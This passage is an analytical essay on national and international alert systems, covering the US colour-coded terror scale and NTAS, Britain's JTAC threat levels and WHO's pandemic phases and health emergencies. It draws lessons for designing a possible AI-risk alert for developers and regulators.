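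Even recipients who wanted to comply did not always know how. In national exercises in 2003 and 2005, officials were unsure what agencies should do at red, the level where knowing this mattered most. One large city planned to evacuate residents into a neighbouring state if terrorists set off a radioactive bomb, but it had not told that state, whose own plan for red included closing the highways.

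### Suspicions of politics

On 27 February 2003 officials lowered the level from orange to yellow, explaining that the threat had evolved and the Hajj was over. But an anonymous administration official told the press that they lowered it because war with Iraq was close, and the administration wanted to be able to raise the level when the war began without going to red, which would mean "shutting down public facilities and could create a real panic". Officials raised the level back to orange eighteen days later. If the anonymous official was right, the yellow level was a poor measure of the danger during those eighteen days.

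By August 2004, three months before the presidential election, about 40% of Americans thought that increases in the alert level were at least partly political. There was some evidence that warnings helped the president. Robb Willer, then a graduate student in sociology at Cornell, ran time-series regressions on terror warnings reported in the *Washington Post*, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004). He compared 26 warnings with 131 Gallup polls from February 2001 to May 2004, as The New York Sun's *Election Desk* reported, but could not measure how long any effect lasted. Shapiro and Cohen report that he found Bush's approval rose about 2.75 points after a warning, allowing for the economy and other events. Approval of his handling of the economy also rose, which is hard to attribute to his actions on terrorism.

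Other researchers did not find the same effect. Davis and Silver, using two national surveys and a series of polls in Michigan up to June 2004, found that orange alerts made people more worried about an attack but did not affect presidential approval. Willer and Adams (2008), in *The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates*, ran an experiment with 1,282 people, about half of whom read a news story about an imminent al-Qaeda attack. The story made readers more concerned about homeland security but did not change their overall preference between John McCain and Barack Obama. Political moderates who read it supported McCain, the candidate of the president's party, less than moderates who did not. So, at least by 2008, a government could not rely on an alert to increase its support. Even if alerts did raise approval, that would not show that officials timed them for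 that purpose.

Ridge himself added to the suspicion. In 2005, after leaving office, he recalled that some people had been "really aggressive" about raising the level, "and we said, 'For that?'" Shapiro and Cohen take this as a tacit admission of political pressure. But Ridge also said that he had sometimes disagreed with the intelligence assessment, so he may have been describing a dispute over the evidence. In his 2009 memoir, he wrote that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Attorney General John Ashcroft had pressed him to raise the level on the eve of the 2004 election, and that he had refused. Frances Townsend, the president's homeland security adviser at the time, denied that politics had played any part.

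The national level stayed at yellow through the election, so by Ridge's own account the pressure failed. Outsiders could not judge whether the request had been reasonable. GAO's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2004) reports that department officials said they used no explicit criteria or quantifiable factors to decide when to change the level. Without published criteria, both a request to raise the level and a refusal look political, even when made in good faith.

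### The 2009 task force

Townsend and William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, chaired a task force that reviewed the system in the summer of 2009. Its members included mayors, governors, police chiefs and company executives, and they heard from Ridge and his successor, Michael Chertoff.

The task force found that institutions such as police forces, state agencies and large companies considered the scale reasonably useful, mainly because it gave them a reason to plan, but that the public was indifferent at best. Half the members wanted to keep the colours because they thought them clear and powerful, and half thought the colours had lost too much credibility to save. All agreed that the system needed substantial reform if the colours stayed, according to the executive summary reproduced by Security Debrief, a homeland security blog.

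The task force proposed cutting the five levels to three and calling the lowest "guarded", since the government would never declare the country at low risk. Alerts would name a region or sector wherever possible, and the government would explain afterwards what had happened to the threat. The task force also wanted a raised alert to drop back to "guarded" within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up, because it had found that the level went up more easily than it came down.

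Three of the five national alerts lasted longer than 15 days, as did the alerts for finance, transit and ordinary flights. Under the proposed rule, someone would have had to justify each of these alerts again. The need was greatest for the flight alert, which the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still showed at orange for all flights in December 2010, more than four years after the plot that prompted it.

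By 2009 even insiders had trouble keeping track of the current alert level. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records the council's unanimous vote for the report. During the discussion, one member, Harold Schaitberger, said that New York, Washington and, he assumed, most big cities had been at "a permanent orange" since 2001. Webster replied that he thought most of the country was at yellow.

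An alert level that never falls can also become a weak legal justification for emergency measures. In November 2002 the city of Columbus, Georgia, made protesters outside a military school go through metal detectors, and later cited the yellow alert in its defence. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in *Bourgeois v. Peters* (2004). The judges noted that the country had been at yellow for over two and a half years, so the level could hardly count as exceptional. They also warned that if police powers depended on the scale, the government could get around the constitutional limits on searches by changing a colour.

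### What the alerts achieved

The later alerts were better. In August 2004 officials warned a few financial districts that they were possible targets, and when officials lifted the alert they pointed to permanent protection that had not existed before. The red alert in August 2006 applied only to flights from Britain and came with a ban on liquids in carry-on bags. Even then the colour may have added nothing, since the information passengers needed was the ban on liquids. Shapiro and Cohen searched five New York newspapers from the following days and found 24 stories containing the words "terror" and "alert", of which six mentioned the colour.

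The transit alert of July 2005 broke the department's own rule. Two years earlier the department had decided to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil. After the London bombings it raised the level for transit to orange while stating that it had no such evidence. The alert lasted five weeks and may have been a sensible precaution against copycat attacks.

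The alerts had one unexpected benefit. In *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (2005), the economists Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok used them to test whether more police on the streets reduce crime. This is hard to test because cities with more crime also hire more police, but the terrorist threats behind the alerts were unrelated to ordinary crime in Washington, D.C. They found less crime in the city on orange days than on yellow ones.

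The finding depends on police having increased their presence, so it is also evidence that at least one city took the early alerts seriously. It does not show whether the alerts stopped terrorists. But one agency told GAO that orange alerts had pulled its staff away from deterring ordinary crime.

### Which faults come from having levels

The warnings of autumn 2001, issued before the colours existed, had no levels, and people complained that they were vague too. A single national colour made it easy to warn Utah about a threat to New York, but the directive had always allowed alerts for one region or industry. Officials took more than two years to use that option.

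The US system attached no set measures to its levels, but some European systems did. France's Vigipirate plan had four colour-coded levels, each requiring particular actions, such as replacing rubbish bins with plastic bags. Spain had a similar plan with three levels. The French and Spanish governments could order these steps, whereas the US federal government would have needed new laws to impose them on states and cities. Because of the same division of powers, federal officials could raise the level while others paid much of the cost, which would also have been a problem with a single unranked alert.

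Incentives better explain why the level got stuck. An official who lowers an alert just before an attack will be blamed, while one who leaves it up too long mostly costs other people money. America's national emergencies are either in force or not, and some of them have also lasted for decades. The five-colour scale added two low levels, green and blue, that no official wanted to use. That left three levels in practice, and yellow came to mean normal.

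Any warning that an administration can issue at its own discretion invites suspicion of political motives, and most of the 26 warnings in Willer's study involved no change of colour. But what officials did in February 2003 was possible only with a scale. They lowered the level so that they could raise it again without reaching the highest level, which carried measures they did not want to take. This can happen wherever the highest level is much more drastic than the one below it. The levels also combined probability and gravity in one word, which a scale could avoid by grading only one of them.

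Shapiro and Cohen propose keeping the colour levels and adding specific protective measures when needed. A colour alone would call only for cheap steps that are useful in any crisis, such as updating telephone lists. To request more, the government would announce, for example, orange plus measures A and C for a named region, choosing the measures from a list already negotiated with states and companies. A measure might be escorts for chemical shipments or twice the usual guards at certain plants. Each measure would have an agreed standard of evidence, stricter for more expensive measures, so a company asked to take measure C would know roughly how strong the intelligence was without seeing it.

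The weakness of this approach is that negotiation takes time and money. The original plan for the scale also relied on recipients to work out their own measures, but gave them no reason to do so. Shapiro and Cohen would start with the 46 most threatened urban areas and make federal grants conditional on taking part.

An American AI alert would need similar agreements unless Congress gave some agency the power to impose the measures. If the government asked developers to restrict their models because of a competitor's confidential test results, they could not judge the evidence for themselves, as that competitor could. They would be in much the same position as the Phoenix police, and would probably respond more weakly to the second or third request than to the first.

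## What replaced the colours, and the British threat levels

In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) replaced the five colours, which much of the public had come to ignore, with the National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS). Janet Napolitano, then the secretary, promised that DHS would tell people about any threat that might affect them and give them whatever information it could. The colour scale had always stood at some level, even when officials had no news. Under NTAS there is normally no alert in force, because DHS issues one only when it has a threat to report.

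The new system had two kinds of alert, according to DHS's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System*. Officials would issue an "elevated" alert for a credible threat whose timing and place were uncertain, and an "imminent" alert for one that was credible, specific and about to happen or already happening. "Elevated" had been the name of the yellow level, but DHS now gave the word a much stricter meaning. Where officials had the information, an alert would name the region, the kind of transport or the infrastructure at risk, and tell people what they could do. Each alert would expire on a stated date unless DHS publicly extended it.

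The end date reversed the incentive that had kept the colours high. An alert with an end date expires unless someone makes a case for extending it.

### From silence to bulletins

DHS issued no alert in the system's first four and a half years, explaining that neither events nor intelligence had reached the required level. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, because the definition of an imminent alert covers attacks in progress and the two brothers who carried out the bombing stayed at large for four days. Officials may have thought an alert pointless while every news channel was covering the manhunt, but then it is unclear what kind of attack would need one.

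Grossman (2015), in *The Problem of Warning*, an honours thesis at Stanford, concluded that the US government had replaced a warning system that didn't work with an "equally broken" one. Grossman attributes the replacement to particular leaders at DHS and to bureaucratic interests that had formed around the system. Gordon Johndroe, a former official in the White House Office of Homeland Security, told Grossman that the warnings before the colours had lacked a baseline, so nobody could tell whether the threat was greater than the week before. The colours had supplied a crude baseline, which disappeared when NTAS replaced them.

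In December 2015, soon after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, Secretary Jeh Johnson added the bulletin, a step below an alert. It covers general trends, including situations that may warrant extra precautions but lack the evidence for an alert. The first came out on 16 December, and the second followed the attack on the Pulse nightclub in Orlando six months later, as HSToday's *DHS Issues New Terror Alert ‘Bulletin’ After Orlando Attack* reported. The advisories that DHS is known to have issued since include no full alert.

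Bulletins soon became routine. Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen extended one in May 2018, according to Security Sales & Integration's *DHS Reissues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin*. In late 2022 Security Magazine reported the seventh since January 2021, which replaced one about to expire. The next ran for six months, and a blogger in Government Technology's *DHS Issues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* remarked on how regularly they appeared. That bulletin expired on 24 November 2023, and DHS did not publish another until 22 June 2025, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025).

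Between 2021 and 2023 the bulletins came close to being a standing middle level. DHS used them to describe a heightened threat that "continues", much as it had left the country at yellow. The 2023 bulletin listed likely targets, but the list was so broad (schools, religious institutions, critical infrastructure, racial minorities and government staff) that few police chiefs could have used it to decide where to send officers. The main difference from yellow is that this run of bulletins ended. The 2023 bulletin expired that November and DHS did not replace it, so no official had to declare the country safer.

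### No advisory in wartime

The same default makes it easy to withhold a warning. In June 2025, the day after American strikes on Iran, DHS published a *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) that predicted low-level cyberattacks and was due to expire on 22 September. Rep. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called it irresponsible to issue the alert without any context (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Threats to the Homeland*, 2025).

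When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, DHS published no advisory. A notice on the NTAS website cited a lapse in federal funding and gave 17 February as the date of the last update, according to HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026). Javed Ali, a former DHS and FBI official, found that explanation hard to believe and told Salon that the department's intelligence office should still have been fully operational (*DHS funding lapse fuels fear of domestic attacks*, 2026).

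Accounts of the White House's role also differed. Jao, Hesson and Bose (2026) reported for Reuters that it had halted a separate bulletin meant for state and local police, which an official said was to check its accuracy. Another official, quoted in Semafor's *‘A lack of consistency’*, denied that anyone had blocked the bulletin and said it was under standard review, while a person close to the White House described a strategy of not frightening the public. Cooke and Hesson (2026) found that the FBI did warn police of an elevated threat from Iran's government in a report dated 20 March. The public received no such report, and in a poll that month 77% of voters thought a terrorist attack on American soil was likely.

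The absence of an advisory reassures people only if they believe officials would have published one in a dangerous month. As an invented example, suppose one month in five is dangerous, and officials publish an advisory in 90% of dangerous months and 10% of ordinary ones. When no advisory appears, a reader's estimate that the month is dangerous should fall from 20% to under 3%. If officials publish in only 30% of dangerous months, because of a shutdown or a wish to avoid alarm, the estimate should fall only to 16%, and people may as well ignore the absence of an advisory.

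Officials continued to describe the danger without using the system. On 14 June 2026 the new secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said the terrorism threat level was "the highest it's ever been" while urging Congress to extend a surveillance power, according to NTD's *Terrorism Threat Level ‘Highest It’s Ever Been’ Amid FISA Lapse* (2026). Nobody can use NTAS to check such a statement, because it has no continuous level to compare with earlier years.

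In September a DHS spokesperson again described a heightened threat. ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) also covered a federal bulletin that its reporter had seen, but did not call it an NTAS advisory. DHS had created the public bulletin for this sort of general danger, but apparently did not issue one this time.

### The British threat levels

Britain has published a terrorism threat level since 1 August 2006. Before that, MI5, the domestic security service, graded threats on a six-step scale for use inside government. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found the scale unclear after the 2002 attacks in Indonesia and asked for more openness after the London bombings of July 2005.

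The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) sets the national level. It works from MI5's headquarters with representatives of 16 departments and agencies, according to Heffer's *How the UK's terror threat levels work*. Its analysts consider the available intelligence, which is rarely specific, along with what terrorists can do, what they intend and how soon they might act. The published criteria contain no formula for turning these judgements into a level, so expert opinion still determines it.

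JTAC's level shows only how likely an attack is. A separate three-step response level indicates how much protection government departments and other sites should apply.

| Threat level | Likelihood of an attack | Response level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Highly unlikely | Normal |
| Moderate | Possible, but not likely | Normal |
| Substantial | Likely | Heightened |
| Severe | Highly likely | Heightened |
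| Critical | Highly likely in the near future | Exceptional |

At the heightened response level, managers consider the national threat together with their own site's weak points and how much risk they find acceptable. A railway terminus and a rural tax office can therefore respond differently to the same threat level, and JTAC doesn't have to consider the burden a rise would place on either of them. The substantial and severe threat levels also lead to the same response level, so JTAC can move between them without moving every site to a new response level.

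JTAC had changed the national level eighteen times by September 2026, nine times up and nine times down. The level covered only international terrorism until July 2019 and has covered every kind since then. MI5 sets a separate level for Northern Ireland, which covers terrorism related to the conflict there.

| Raised | New level | Event within the previous day | Lowered from that level |
|---|---|---|---|
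| 10 August 2006 | Critical | Discovery of a plot against airliners | 13 August 2006 |
| 30 June 2007 | Critical | Attack on Glasgow Airport | 4 July 2007 |
| 22 January 2010 | Severe | None in Britain | 11 July 2011 |
| 29 August 2014 | Severe | None in Britain | 4 November 2019, after two short rises |
| 23 May 2017 | Critical | Manchester Arena bombing | 27 May 2017 |
| 15 September 2017 | Critical | Parsons Green train bombing | 17 September 2017 |
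| 3 November 2020 | Severe | Attack in Vienna | 4 February 2021 |
| 15 November 2021 | Severe | Liverpool hospital bombing | 9 February 2022 |
| 30 April 2026 | Severe | Stabbings in Golders Green, London | Still severe in September 2026 |

The level stood at severe for about ten and a half of those twenty years, at substantial for more than nine and a half, and at critical for thirteen days. JTAC has never used low or moderate, just as American officials never used green or blue. The government guide *Terrorism and national emergencies* states that the levels have no expiry date, so for each of the nine reductions somebody had to decide that the danger had fallen.

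The rises are less encouraging for a government that wants to act before any harm occurs. Seven of the nine came within a day of an attack or the discovery of a plot. That timing makes sense for rises to critical, since accomplices may still be at large, but three of the seven were rises to severe.

On 29 April 2026 an attacker stabbed two Jewish men in Golders Green. JTAC completed a review and raised the threat level to severe the next day (Jarvis, *UK National Threat Level*, 2026). The government's announcement, *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026), attributed the rise only partly to the stabbings and said the threat from Islamist and extreme right-wing individuals and small groups had been growing "for some time". If so, some of the evidence for severe existed before the stabbings. The stabbings may have supplied the last evidence JTAC needed, but an AI alert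 issued only after a comparable event would come too late to be of much use.

It is harder to decide whether Golders Green was a missed event, meaning a harmful event that happens when the level is too low to prompt protection. The level was substantial, which already meant that an attack was "likely" and that sites were supposed to be at the heightened response. The same was true in autumn 2021, when terrorists murdered the MP Sir David Amess and, a month later, bombed the Liverpool hospital.

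But in 2026 the government also added £25 million to the £33 million it had already committed that year to protecting Jewish communities. Several antisemitic arson attacks had taken place in London before the stabbings. A single national level could not show that the danger was concentrated on synagogues and Jewish schools, much as a national orange alert had given people in Utah little information about New York.

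The April announcement did make the scale more precise by defining severe as meaning that an attack is highly likely "in the next six months". The 2021 definition gave no period. Having one lets outsiders begin to compare JTAC's judgements with what happens. The level was still severe on 22 September, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026). In October the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, attributed the increased threat "in significant part" to extreme right-wing terrorism, as Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* reported.

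### Does independence explain its survival?

British ministers regularly stress that they do not choose the level. When Prime Minister Theresa May announced the move to critical after the Parsons Green bombing, she called JTAC an independent organisation, in a statement reproduced in MI5's *Threat level for Northern Ireland related terrorism in Northern Ireland reduced*. JTAC had also raised the level to critical in May of that year, sixteen days before a general election, and lowered it four days later. In the United States, where a cabinet secretary set the colour, such timing would probably have added to the suspicions of 2004.

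Independence may also make it easier to lower a level. A week after JTAC lowered the level from critical in May 2017, terrorists killed eight people around London Bridge, and journalists asked whether the reduction had been a mistake. An official worried about their career might have decided it was safer to leave the next alert in place. But when the level returned to critical that September, JTAC lowered it after two days.

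Ministers can still use a level they did not set. When the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, responded to the rise in April 2026, the government announced new police funding and promised to fast-track a law against people acting for hostile states. Mullin's remark in June also served a legislative purpose, but he offered only his own description, whereas British analysts had already made a judgement on a published scale.

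Cost is at least as plausible an explanation. American cities paid for extra police at orange and then stopped responding. British sites can stay at severe for years because they can sustain the measures in the heightened response, and JTAC has kept the most demanding level to a few days at a time. France has kept its Vigipirate plan without an independent body like JTAC. The prime minister sets the level, and the plan's four colours were replaced with two levels in 2014 and three in 2016. Britain adopted independent assessment and a separate response together, so it is impossible to tell from its record alone how much each contributed.

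The scale also requires little of the public, who need only stay alert and report what worries them. The government describes the levels as a tool for security practitioners, including the police. After the April rise, ProtectUK (2026), a police advice service for businesses and venues, passed on JTAC's reasons and assured readers that the police and their partners were doing all they could to protect them. It is unclear whether most people can tell "likely" from "highly likely", but the system would work much the same if they couldn't, so its twenty-year survival is weak evidence of public trust.

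An AI alert could divide the work in a similar way. A body that tests models would publish its view of the danger, and a regulator would decide what developers must do about it, taking account of how each one stores its models and who can use them. The testers would have less reason to soften a finding because of the cost of a restriction. They would also need to publish on fixed dates, even when nothing had changed, so that nobody mistook a missed review for a sign of safety. Dangerous capabilities rarely disappear once developers know how to build them, so the level might stay high for years, and companies would need to be able to sustain the measures attached to it.

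## WHO pandemic phases and the international health emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) influenza scale measured only how far a new virus had spread, so it graded a single factor, as the British threat level does. In 2009 WHO raised the scale to its top level for a virus that made most patients only mildly ill, and it lost a good deal of trust as a result. WHO can also declare an international health emergency, which is a binary decision, but many governments did little when it declared one for COVID-19 in January 2020. Its member states have since added a level above that declaration, after considering one below it.

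### Six phases for influenza

WHO published its first influenza pandemic plan in 1999. The revision in use when swine flu appeared, *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* (2009), had six phases.

| Phase | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | No influenza virus circulating in animals has infected people, as far as anyone knows |
| 2 | An animal influenza virus has infected people and could become a pandemic threat |
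| 3 | The virus causes scattered cases or small clusters but doesn't spread well between people |
| 4 | The virus spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community |
| 5 | Sustained outbreaks occur in at least two countries of one WHO region |
| 6 | Sustained outbreaks also occur in at least one country of another region |

Phases 1 to 3 were for preparation and phases 4 to 6 for response, and WHO based the descriptions on "observable phenomena". This made the triggers much clearer than those for the American colours, because anyone with the outbreak reports could check whether the facts matched the phase. But the phases didn't take into account how ill people became, so a virus that killed one patient in fifty would go through them in the same way as one that killed one in five thousand.

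In early 2009 the level stood at phase 3 because of H5N1 bird flu, which had infected several hundred people but rarely spread from person to person. Then a new H1N1 virus, soon known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, raised the level to phase 4 on 27 April, to phase 5 on 29 April and to phase 6 on 11 June.

During the H1N1 pandemic, Phase 4 lasted two days, too short to be of much use. A country with an outbreak at this phase was supposed to consult WHO urgently about a rapid containment operation, according to NNUH's *WHO Pandemic Phases*, a British hospital's copy of the guidance. This operation would try to stop the virus where it started, mainly with antiviral drugs. But H1N1 reached several countries within days, and WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), a committee's review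 of WHO's response, concluded that containment had never really been feasible.

Phase 5 lasted 43 days. At WHO's annual assembly in May, Britain, Japan and several other countries urged Chan to consider severity as well as spread before she declared a pandemic, but she could not do so under the published definition. By 11 June there were nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, with outbreaks well outside the Americas, and she moved to phase 6.

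WHO then had to announce its highest alert level while explaining that the disease was not very dangerous. WHO's *What is phase 6?* (2009) called the pandemic's severity moderate because most people recovered without medical care and severe illness was about as common as in an ordinary flu season. The next day, Shin Young-soo, WHO's director for the Western Pacific, said in a press release that phase 6 "is not a sign the disease has grown more dangerous" (WHO, 2009).

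### What phase 6 set off

Under the cost-loss rule, governments need to know more than how far a disease has spread. Once a pandemic has arrived, the probability of harm is close to 1, so an intervention is worth making if the loss it averts is larger than its cost. Phase 6 indicated that a pandemic had arrived, but not how large the loss would be.

Suppose a virus infects 12 million people in a country of 60 million, and a $1 billion vaccination programme would halve the deaths. If the virus kills one infected person in 5,000, the programme saves 1,200 lives at about $830,000 each. If it kills one in 50, the programme saves 120,000 lives at about $8,300 each. A rich government might pay for the programme in either case, but it would want to close schools for months only in the second, even though the pandemic phase would be the same in both.

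When the outbreak began, about three-quarters of countries had pandemic plans, according to WHO's review committee, and many of these plans used WHO's phase numbers to trigger national measures. Countries had mostly been preparing for H5N1, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, so the planned measures suited a far deadlier virus than the one that caused the outbreak.

Vaccine contracts were the most expensive of these measures. Factories need months to make a new influenza vaccine and have to stop making the seasonal one first, so a government that waits for a pandemic before ordering may be last in the queue. Several European governments, including Britain's, had signed contracts years earlier that reserved supplies and took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. A number set by an outside body is a sensible trigger for a contract because neither the buyer nor the seller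 can manipulate it. But WHO's phases described where a virus had spread, and these contracts meant that declaring a pandemic also committed governments to buy vaccine, whether or not it would be needed.

Much of the vaccine that European governments ordered for the 2009 H1N1 pandemic went unused. France, which negotiated its orders that summer, bought 94 million doses, vaccinated fewer than 6 million people and tried to cancel 50 million doses in January 2010. Other European governments also cancelled orders or gave vaccine away.

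WHO applied its definition correctly when it declared a pandemic in 2009. CIDRAP's *Fineberg* reported estimates of 105,700 to 395,600 deaths. This is similar to a relatively mild flu season, although the victims were younger than usual, so more years of life were lost. But a decade of warnings about bird flu had led the public to expect a catastrophe at the top alert level. People who expect a catastrophe and get a mild illness feel misled, even if every official statement was accurate.

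### The charges and the review

The critics complained mainly that WHO had changed the definition of a pandemic and had been influenced by drug companies. The first complaint arose from a page on WHO's website that had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition depended only on spread. WHO removed the phrase without notice in spring 2009, shortly before declaring a pandemic that did not fit that description.

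In June 2010 the journalists Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter published an investigation in the BMJ, a British medical journal. They found that some of the experts who had helped write WHO's earlier guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had been paid by companies that made these products, and that WHO had not published these ties. They also criticised WHO for keeping secret the names of the Emergency Committee, the experts who advised Chan on the phases. Without the names, readers could not check whether any of these experts had a financial interest.

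The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is made up of members of national parliaments, published a report the same month. In it, the British MP Paul Flynn accused WHO and European governments of lacking transparency, wasting large sums of public money and causing unjustified fear. These claims went further than the BMJ's evidence could support. The undisclosed payments show that a conflict of interest existed, but not that it changed a decision, and the virus had spread widely enough to meet the criteria for phase 6 regardless of who was on the committee.

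Chan replied in a letter to the BMJ that commercial interests had not entered her decisions "for one second". WHO argued that it had followed fixed criteria, that it had called the pandemic moderate from the start, and that it had withheld the committee's names to protect members from outside pressure. These are reasonable answers to the charge of corruption, but they don't explain why WHO had kept a scale whose top level could mean either a mild illness or a disaster.

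Chan had also proposed an independent review, led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine. IP-Watch's *Committee nears final review of WHO performance on H1N1 pandemic* (2011) lists undue influence by the drug industry among the questions the review considered. The review committee was not wholly independent, because WHO had convened it and supplied its support staff. But its hearings were open to the press, it could read internal documents, and it took evidence from Flynn and the BMJ's editor as well as from vaccine manufacturers.

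The final report found no evidence of malfeasance. It also supported several of the critics' complaints. WHO's review committee concluded that:

- WHO had no consistent and understandable measure of the pandemic's severity, although severity affects both government policy and personal decisions.
- By changing its web pages without explanation, and then being slow to admit its part in the confusion, WHO had invited suspicion that it was changing the definition.
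- Keeping the committee's names secret had made people suspect that WHO had something to hide, and its procedures for managing advisers' conflicts of interest were not open or thorough enough.
- The phases were "needlessly complex", with more stages than there were different responses.

The last finding applies to any graded scale. If two levels call for the same measures, as Britain's substantial and severe threat levels do, moving between them mostly attracts attention. WHO went from phase 4 to phase 5 in two days, and each move set off news coverage and meetings worldwide. The committee thought phases were more useful for planning before a pandemic than for managing one.

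The reviewers were more sympathetic to the decision to respond strongly. In April 2009 nobody knew how dangerous the virus was, and public health officials generally prefer to err on the side of safety. The review did not assess whether the response was worth its cost. A government could have erred on the side of safety for less money by signing vaccine contracts that let it reduce its order once the severity was known. A scale that graded severity separately would have made such a clause easier to write.

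### Four phases without instructions

In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four: interpandemic (between pandemics), alert (when a new type of influenza has been identified in people), pandemic, and transition (as the global risk falls). WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* describes the phases as unconnected to national or local action. Each country is to assess its own risk and scale its measures to the severity it sees.

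The new phases take severity into account, according to WHO (2013), but they give only an "average" of the global situation. During the alert phase, one country might be fighting an outbreak while another is still preparing, and the earlier single global number was a poor guide for both.

This removes the problem of 2009, because contracts and plans that follow the guidance no longer depend on WHO's phase. It also removes most of the reason for having an alert level. The 2013 phases have a deciding body and an audience but no pre-planned measures, so a country without its own plan learns only that the global average has changed. Britain has separate response levels for this purpose, but WHO could not easily set such levels for nearly two hundred governments with different resources.

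The phases cover only influenza, so they did not apply when a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019. WHO's only formal alarm was a binary declaration.

### The international health emergency

WHO's emergency declaration comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties that governs how countries report and respond to disease. By the time SARS spread in 2003, the older regulations had been narrowed to plague, cholera and yellow fever. The 2005 version covers any health hazard and allows WHO's director-general to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". To qualify, an event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

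WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an international health emergency after taking advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The director-general then issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers, which expire after three months unless renewed. The declaration has no expiry date and gives WHO no power to compel governments. WHO's 2011 review committee called the lack of enforceable sanctions the most important structural shortcoming of the International Health Regulations. Unlike an American national emergency, which gives the president legal powers, an international health emergency mostly gives governments advice and a reason to spend money.

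| Disease | Emergency declared | Emergency ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | August 2010 |
| Polio | May 2014 | Still in force in mid-2025 |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | March 2016 |
| Zika | February 2016 | November 2016 |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | July 2019 | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2023 |
| Mpox | July 2022 | May 2023 |
| Mpox, new variant | August 2024 | September 2025 |
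| Ebola, Bundibugyo virus | May 2026 | Still in force in November 2026 |

The WHO has used the same binary declaration for COVID-19, which killed millions, and for the campaign to eradicate the last few hundred cases of polio a year. The polio emergency has lasted so long because ending it might look like a loss of interest, which is much the same reason the American emergencies have lasted.

### Eight days and forty-one days

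The Emergency Committee first met on the coronavirus on 22 January 2020. China had reported more than 500 cases and 17 deaths, and a handful of travellers had taken the virus abroad. The members disagreed about whether this was an international emergency, and they were still divided when they met again the next day. Several thought it was too early for an all-or-nothing declaration. The committee suggested that WHO consider a more nuanced system with an intermediate alert level, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, held off declaring an emergency.

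The WHO Director-General declared COVID-19 an international health emergency on 30 January 2020, after the emergency committee changed its mind. By then China had over 7,700 confirmed cases, and fewer than a hundred were known elsewhere. On 11 March, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries, he said that COVID-19 could be "characterized as a pandemic". The regulations gave the word no legal meaning and set no procedure for using it.

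In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, judged that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020. The Panel also found that many countries essentially did nothing in response to the January declaration and acted only after WHO used the word "pandemic" in March, as Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB* recounts. The Panel called February 2020 a lost month. It thought that the rules had held back rapid action and that officials should have applied the precautionary principle to the early evidence.

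The word "pandemic" itself may not have made the difference. Italy locked down nationwide on 9 March, two days before Tedros used the word, because its hospitals were filling up. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, but by then the virus was spreading in several American cities and share prices had collapsed. Governments had much more evidence in March than in January, and many would probably have acted that week whatever WHO had called the disease.

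Some governments raised their own alerts before WHO declared an international emergency. South Korea, which had suffered a serious outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015, has a four-level alert for infectious diseases. It raised the alert to the second level on 20 January 2020, when it found its first case, and to the third on 27 January, three days before WHO's declaration. That day officials asked medical companies to develop a test, and they approved the first one about a week later. South Korea moved to the highest level on 23 February, after a large outbreak in the city of Daegu. Its experience suggests that the intermediate levels were useful because ministries already knew what to do at each one.

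The first delay in early 2020 lasted at most eight days, from 22 to 30 January, and came from the Emergency Committee's doubts about a binary declaration. The second lasted up to 41 days, from 30 January to 11 March, because governments did not act. An intermediate alert might have shortened the first delay but probably not the second, because a government that ignored WHO's highest alarm was unlikely to respond to a lower one.

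WHO did have a graded assessment at the time. By late January its situation reports rated the risk "very high" in China and "high" globally, and on 28 February WHO raised the global rating to "very high". Few people outside public health noticed. The grades came with no measures, and officials elsewhere were watching for the declaration.

### The lower step that fell away

In 2016, a committee that reviewed the response to Ebola in West Africa proposed an intermediate alert level called an "International Public Health Alert", but governments did not adopt it. After COVID-19, the United States proposed both an intermediate alert and regional emergencies, and South Korea, New Zealand, Russia and India made similar proposals, according to TWN, an advocacy group that followed the negotiations. Devex's *WHO working group proposes ways to boost health emergencies response* reported that a group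 of member states wanted to discuss whether either kind of alert was feasible.

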